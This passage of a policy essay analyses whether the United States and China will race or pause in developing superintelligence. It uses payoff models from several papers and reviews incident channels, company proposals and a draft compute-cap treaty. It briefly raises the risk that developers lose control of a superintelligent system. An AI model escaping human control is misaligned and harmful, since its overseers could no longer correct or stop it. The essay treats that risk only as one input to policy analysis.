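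The first danger is war. If China believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have reason to attack the data centers before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this risk only if China did not understand the threat, did not know how far along the project was, or thought it could win the race itself. If China did not understand the threat, there would be no race to win. Hiding such a large project would be very hard. If China thought it could win, the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety. Good security would keep Chinese spies from stealing the research and erasing the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

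The second danger is that the makers of a system that could defeat any army might lose control of it, which would put them under threat too. The system could give a decisive advantage only if it improved so fast that rivals had no time to respond, and that would leave its makers little time to work out how to control it. The third danger is that an American victory might end American democracy, because the few people in charge of the system would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

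Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and not a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in nine. They therefore think a treaty could work even if verification is far from perfect. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the chance would have to be more than one in two.

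They also give an example in which a rational state would still race. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. It builds, because 10 percent is less than 20. So the case for restraint depends on whether an agreement can make the rival's project less likely than loss of control.

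The argument works well against someone who expects a decisive advantage, but less well against a government that expects AI to strengthen its forces gradually, as radar and computers did. Such a government has less reason to fear a preventive attack or a sudden loss of control, so it will see less reason to stop. The conduct of armed forces in 2026 fits the expectation of gradual gains at least as well as that of a decisive advantage.

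### A race between two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models how bad a disaster would have to be for a pause to be in each state's own interest. A simplified version of their model illustrates the reasoning.

Winning the race is worth 1 and losing it is worth 0. If both states pause, each gets 0.5. If either races, there is a 15 percent chance of a disaster that lowers each state's payoff by C, where C = 1 means the disaster is as bad as winning is good. A state that races alone wins unless the disaster happens. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows one state's expected payoff.

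| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| State races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival pauses, a state does better by racing only if 0.85 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, so C must be below about 2.3. If the rival races, the state always does better by racing too, because the risk of disaster is the same either way and racing gives it a chance of winning.

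If a disaster has a C of 1, a state gets 0.70 by racing while its rival pauses, but only 0.5 if both pause. Both states therefore race and end up with 0.275 each, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If C is 5, racing while the rival pauses brings only 0.10, so a state that trusts its rival to pause will pause too. But a state that pauses while its rival races can expect −0.75, compared with −0.325 if both race, so its choice now depends on how much it trusts its rival. The worse the disaster, the less trust a state needs to pause.

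| Cost of disaster (C) | How sure a state must be that its rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 3 | 81% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 20 | 14% |

The full model includes how far one state is ahead, how much better it is to win than to lose, and how uncertain the technology is. It also assumes that a state which pauses can still win the race, only more slowly and safely. Roussel and colleagues find four possible "worlds", depending on which outcomes are stable:

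- In Preemption, both states race.
- In Trust, they may both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears a disaster and will probably win anyway, but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause.

The next table applies their formulas to a race in which the loser gets nothing, racing carries a 15 percent risk, and both states are fairly sure what it would take to build a superintelligence.

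| Leader's chance of winning if both act alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 90% | C below 1.0 | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 | Above 3.7 |

These thresholds would mostly fall if losing the race were less terrible or the technology more uncertain. For example, if the states are evenly matched and the loser still gets 0.3, a mutual pause becomes stable at a C of about 0.8 instead of 1.6.

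Safe Harmony has no counterpart in the simplified version of the model, where a state that pauses alone is sure to lose. In the full model, that state would still have about an 18 percent chance of winning against an equal rival, and its victory would be safe. What the model calls a moratorium is therefore closer to careful development than to a halt. If an agreement stopped everyone for decades, nobody would win during the pause, and a state that complied while its rival cheated could not count on that 18 percent chance. The simplified version is probably the better guide to a long halt, and in that version trust is always necessary.

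### A leader that expects to stay ahead

Daley, writing on the lessons of arms control for AI, argues that if a large enough lead in frontier AI would become a lasting monopoly, the follower might welcome monitoring but the leader would have no incentive to join any such bargain. The simplified model supports this. If the leader thinks a monopoly would raise the value of winning from 1 to 3, and a pause is still worth 0.5, it will race against a rival that pauses unless C is above about 13.7.

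In the full model, by contrast, a leader is more willing to pause than a follower. The two results differ because Roussel and colleagues assume that the leader keeps its lead during a pause. In a real halt, the follower might catch up, for example through spying or better algorithms. The United States insisted in 1946 on keeping its bombs until international control was working, and it would probably want similar protection for a lead in AI.

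The American lead in AI is now fairly short. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Mahmood puts the lead at six to twelve months and reports that American policymakers want to extend it to as much as two years before negotiating. China makes only about 4 percent as much AI computing power as the United States does, so these policymakers think tighter export controls would persuade Beijing to settle before its position got worse.

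Mahmood objects that past treaties on strategic weapons came either between equals or after one side had decided that it could not win. The record mostly supports this. SALT I came after the Soviet Union had caught up, and Japan accepted a smaller navy in 1922 partly because it expected to lose a building race. Japan's case also gives the American plan some support. But a longer lead would make a monopoly look more likely to Washington just as Beijing was becoming ready to deal, and it would make China more tempted to cheat on a pause. In the full model, a follower facing an equal will pause alongside it once C reaches 1.6, but a follower with a one in ten chance of winning will do so only once C reaches 3.7.

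Leaders may also think the disaster is much less likely than the 15 percent that Roussel and colleagues use. That figure is based on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. If the risk is 5 percent, the threshold in the simplified version rises from 2.3 to 9, and if it is 1 percent, to 49. Both governments have to be above the threshold, and each has to believe that the other is.

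Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about AI is growing, and cite open letters, opinion polls, and Britain's AI safety summit and President Biden's order on AI safety, both in 2023. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Lonergan quotes him as saying in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese government may have a different reason for concern. Mahmood reports that China's spy chief has called AI a serious threat to Communist Party rule. A party that fears losing power might consider even a controlled superintelligence a disaster if the wrong people controlled it.

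A frightening accident could change minds, but the record is mixed. The Cuban missile crisis helped bring about the test ban within a year, while the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk did not stop the Soviet biological program. Finke expects governments that strongly believe in a danger to accept more intrusive inspections, and cites President Kennedy's reported estimate that the missile crisis had at least a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war. Yet Kennedy could not agree with Khrushchev on how many inspections to allow.

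### What governments and companies have done so far

Before Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, American officials proposed a way for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. According to the American summary of the visit, the leaders agreed to a regular dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese summary added that AI must stay under human control. The arrangement is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and so reduces the risk of accidental war. Lonergan does not count it as arms control, because it would not limit development or change the balance of power and has no verification.

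Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such promise in the written statements.

On November 21 governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat, a news site, reported that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. In 1995, by contrast, the Pentagon was willing to give up blinding lasers, a weapon of modest value, and negotiators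 finished a binding protocol within weeks. Armed forces are now building organizations around autonomous weapons.

AI companies' proposals go further than those of governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for American laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors.

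Sacks questions Anthropic's motives, and the company does have a commercial interest in how the rules turn out, but a rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still reduce a danger. The effect on the American lead is a more serious problem. A delay of two or three months would use up around a third of a seven-month lead. If China did not delay as well, a few such delays could use up all of it, unless the Americans made progress in other ways meanwhile. So the United States could accept one or two delays without China, but probably not a permanent rule requiring them.

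OpenAI made its own proposal on November 30. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company wants the leading developers to agree on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and to loosen the limits as safety methods improve. Its leaders wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. A promise of this kind is easy to keep until someone has to decide whether a particular model exceeds the agreed limit.

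The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, provides for internal safety controls and outside audits. Mahmood points out that it has no legal force and does not cover autonomous weapons.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go much further than any of these. It would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The treaty would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. A council led by the United States and China would run it, and members would press other countries to join, with sanctions if necessary.

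Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such a treaty would give up the American lead and that the political will for it does not exist. They argue that a country cannot do much alone. They estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

### Which restraints are likelier

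The record suggests that narrow bans are most likely to succeed when they cover uses that no great power much wants. A promise never to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons is the easiest to secure, since no leader has an obvious reason to hand over that decision. The United States and China already agreed in 2024 that humans should control it. The Arms Control Association notes that governments have no common definition of human control and no way to hold each other to it. Such a promise might therefore change little, much like the treaty that bans nuclear weapons from the seabed. Requiring AI developers to block help with pathogens would achieve more, because some might not do so otherwise. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, this requirement would be hard to verify, but states can tolerate some cheating on a capability that gives them little advantage over each other.

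Notification is also fairly likely. Daley describes an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let a joint body check the records of chip use. Both could continue development, so neither would give up a weapon, but each would give up some secrecy in return for less fear of a surprise. This makes sense only if neither expects a small lead to turn into a monopoly, and if responding to a surprise in a hurry would be worse than losing that secrecy. Fujimoto and Benz likewise suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and that confidence-building measures are a more practical start.

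A cap on computing power is less likely than either, but still possible. Governments have capped things they could count, such as battleships and missile launchers, and large data centers are easy to see. A cap would probably have to leave both the United States and China with strong military AI, as the naval treaties left each side with a fleet. It would also need terms that both countries could accept while one was ahead. Like SALT I, it would push competition into areas it didn't limit, in this case algorithms and training data.

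Scher and colleagues try to close that gap by banning some research, which takes their draft beyond the usual limits of arms control. The ABM Treaty did not restrict research, and the Biological Weapons Convention allows it for defense. Research needs fewer people and less equipment than a missile field, so inspectors would have to interview scientists and rely on whistleblowers. They could also learn a great deal about both countries' other AI work.

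Governments are likely to sign rules on how armed forces may use autonomous weapons or cyber tools, because such rules let them keep the weapons. The record of submarines and bombers suggests that armed forces would break many of these rules in a major war, particularly if obeying them meant giving up the speed they had bought the weapons for.

The record gives little reason to expect a halt while one country is ahead, its armed forces expect large gains from the next models, and its leaders doubt that a disaster is likely. No agreement has made a leading power give up a capability it thought might be decisive. The INF Treaty is the nearest exception, since Gorbachev gave up missiles that his generals prized, but those missiles were not decisive and he kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. A government that halted AI development would keep its existing models and the rest of its arsenal,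 so it would sacrifice less than it would have by abolishing the atomic bomb in 1946, but it would still have to believe that its rival had stopped too.
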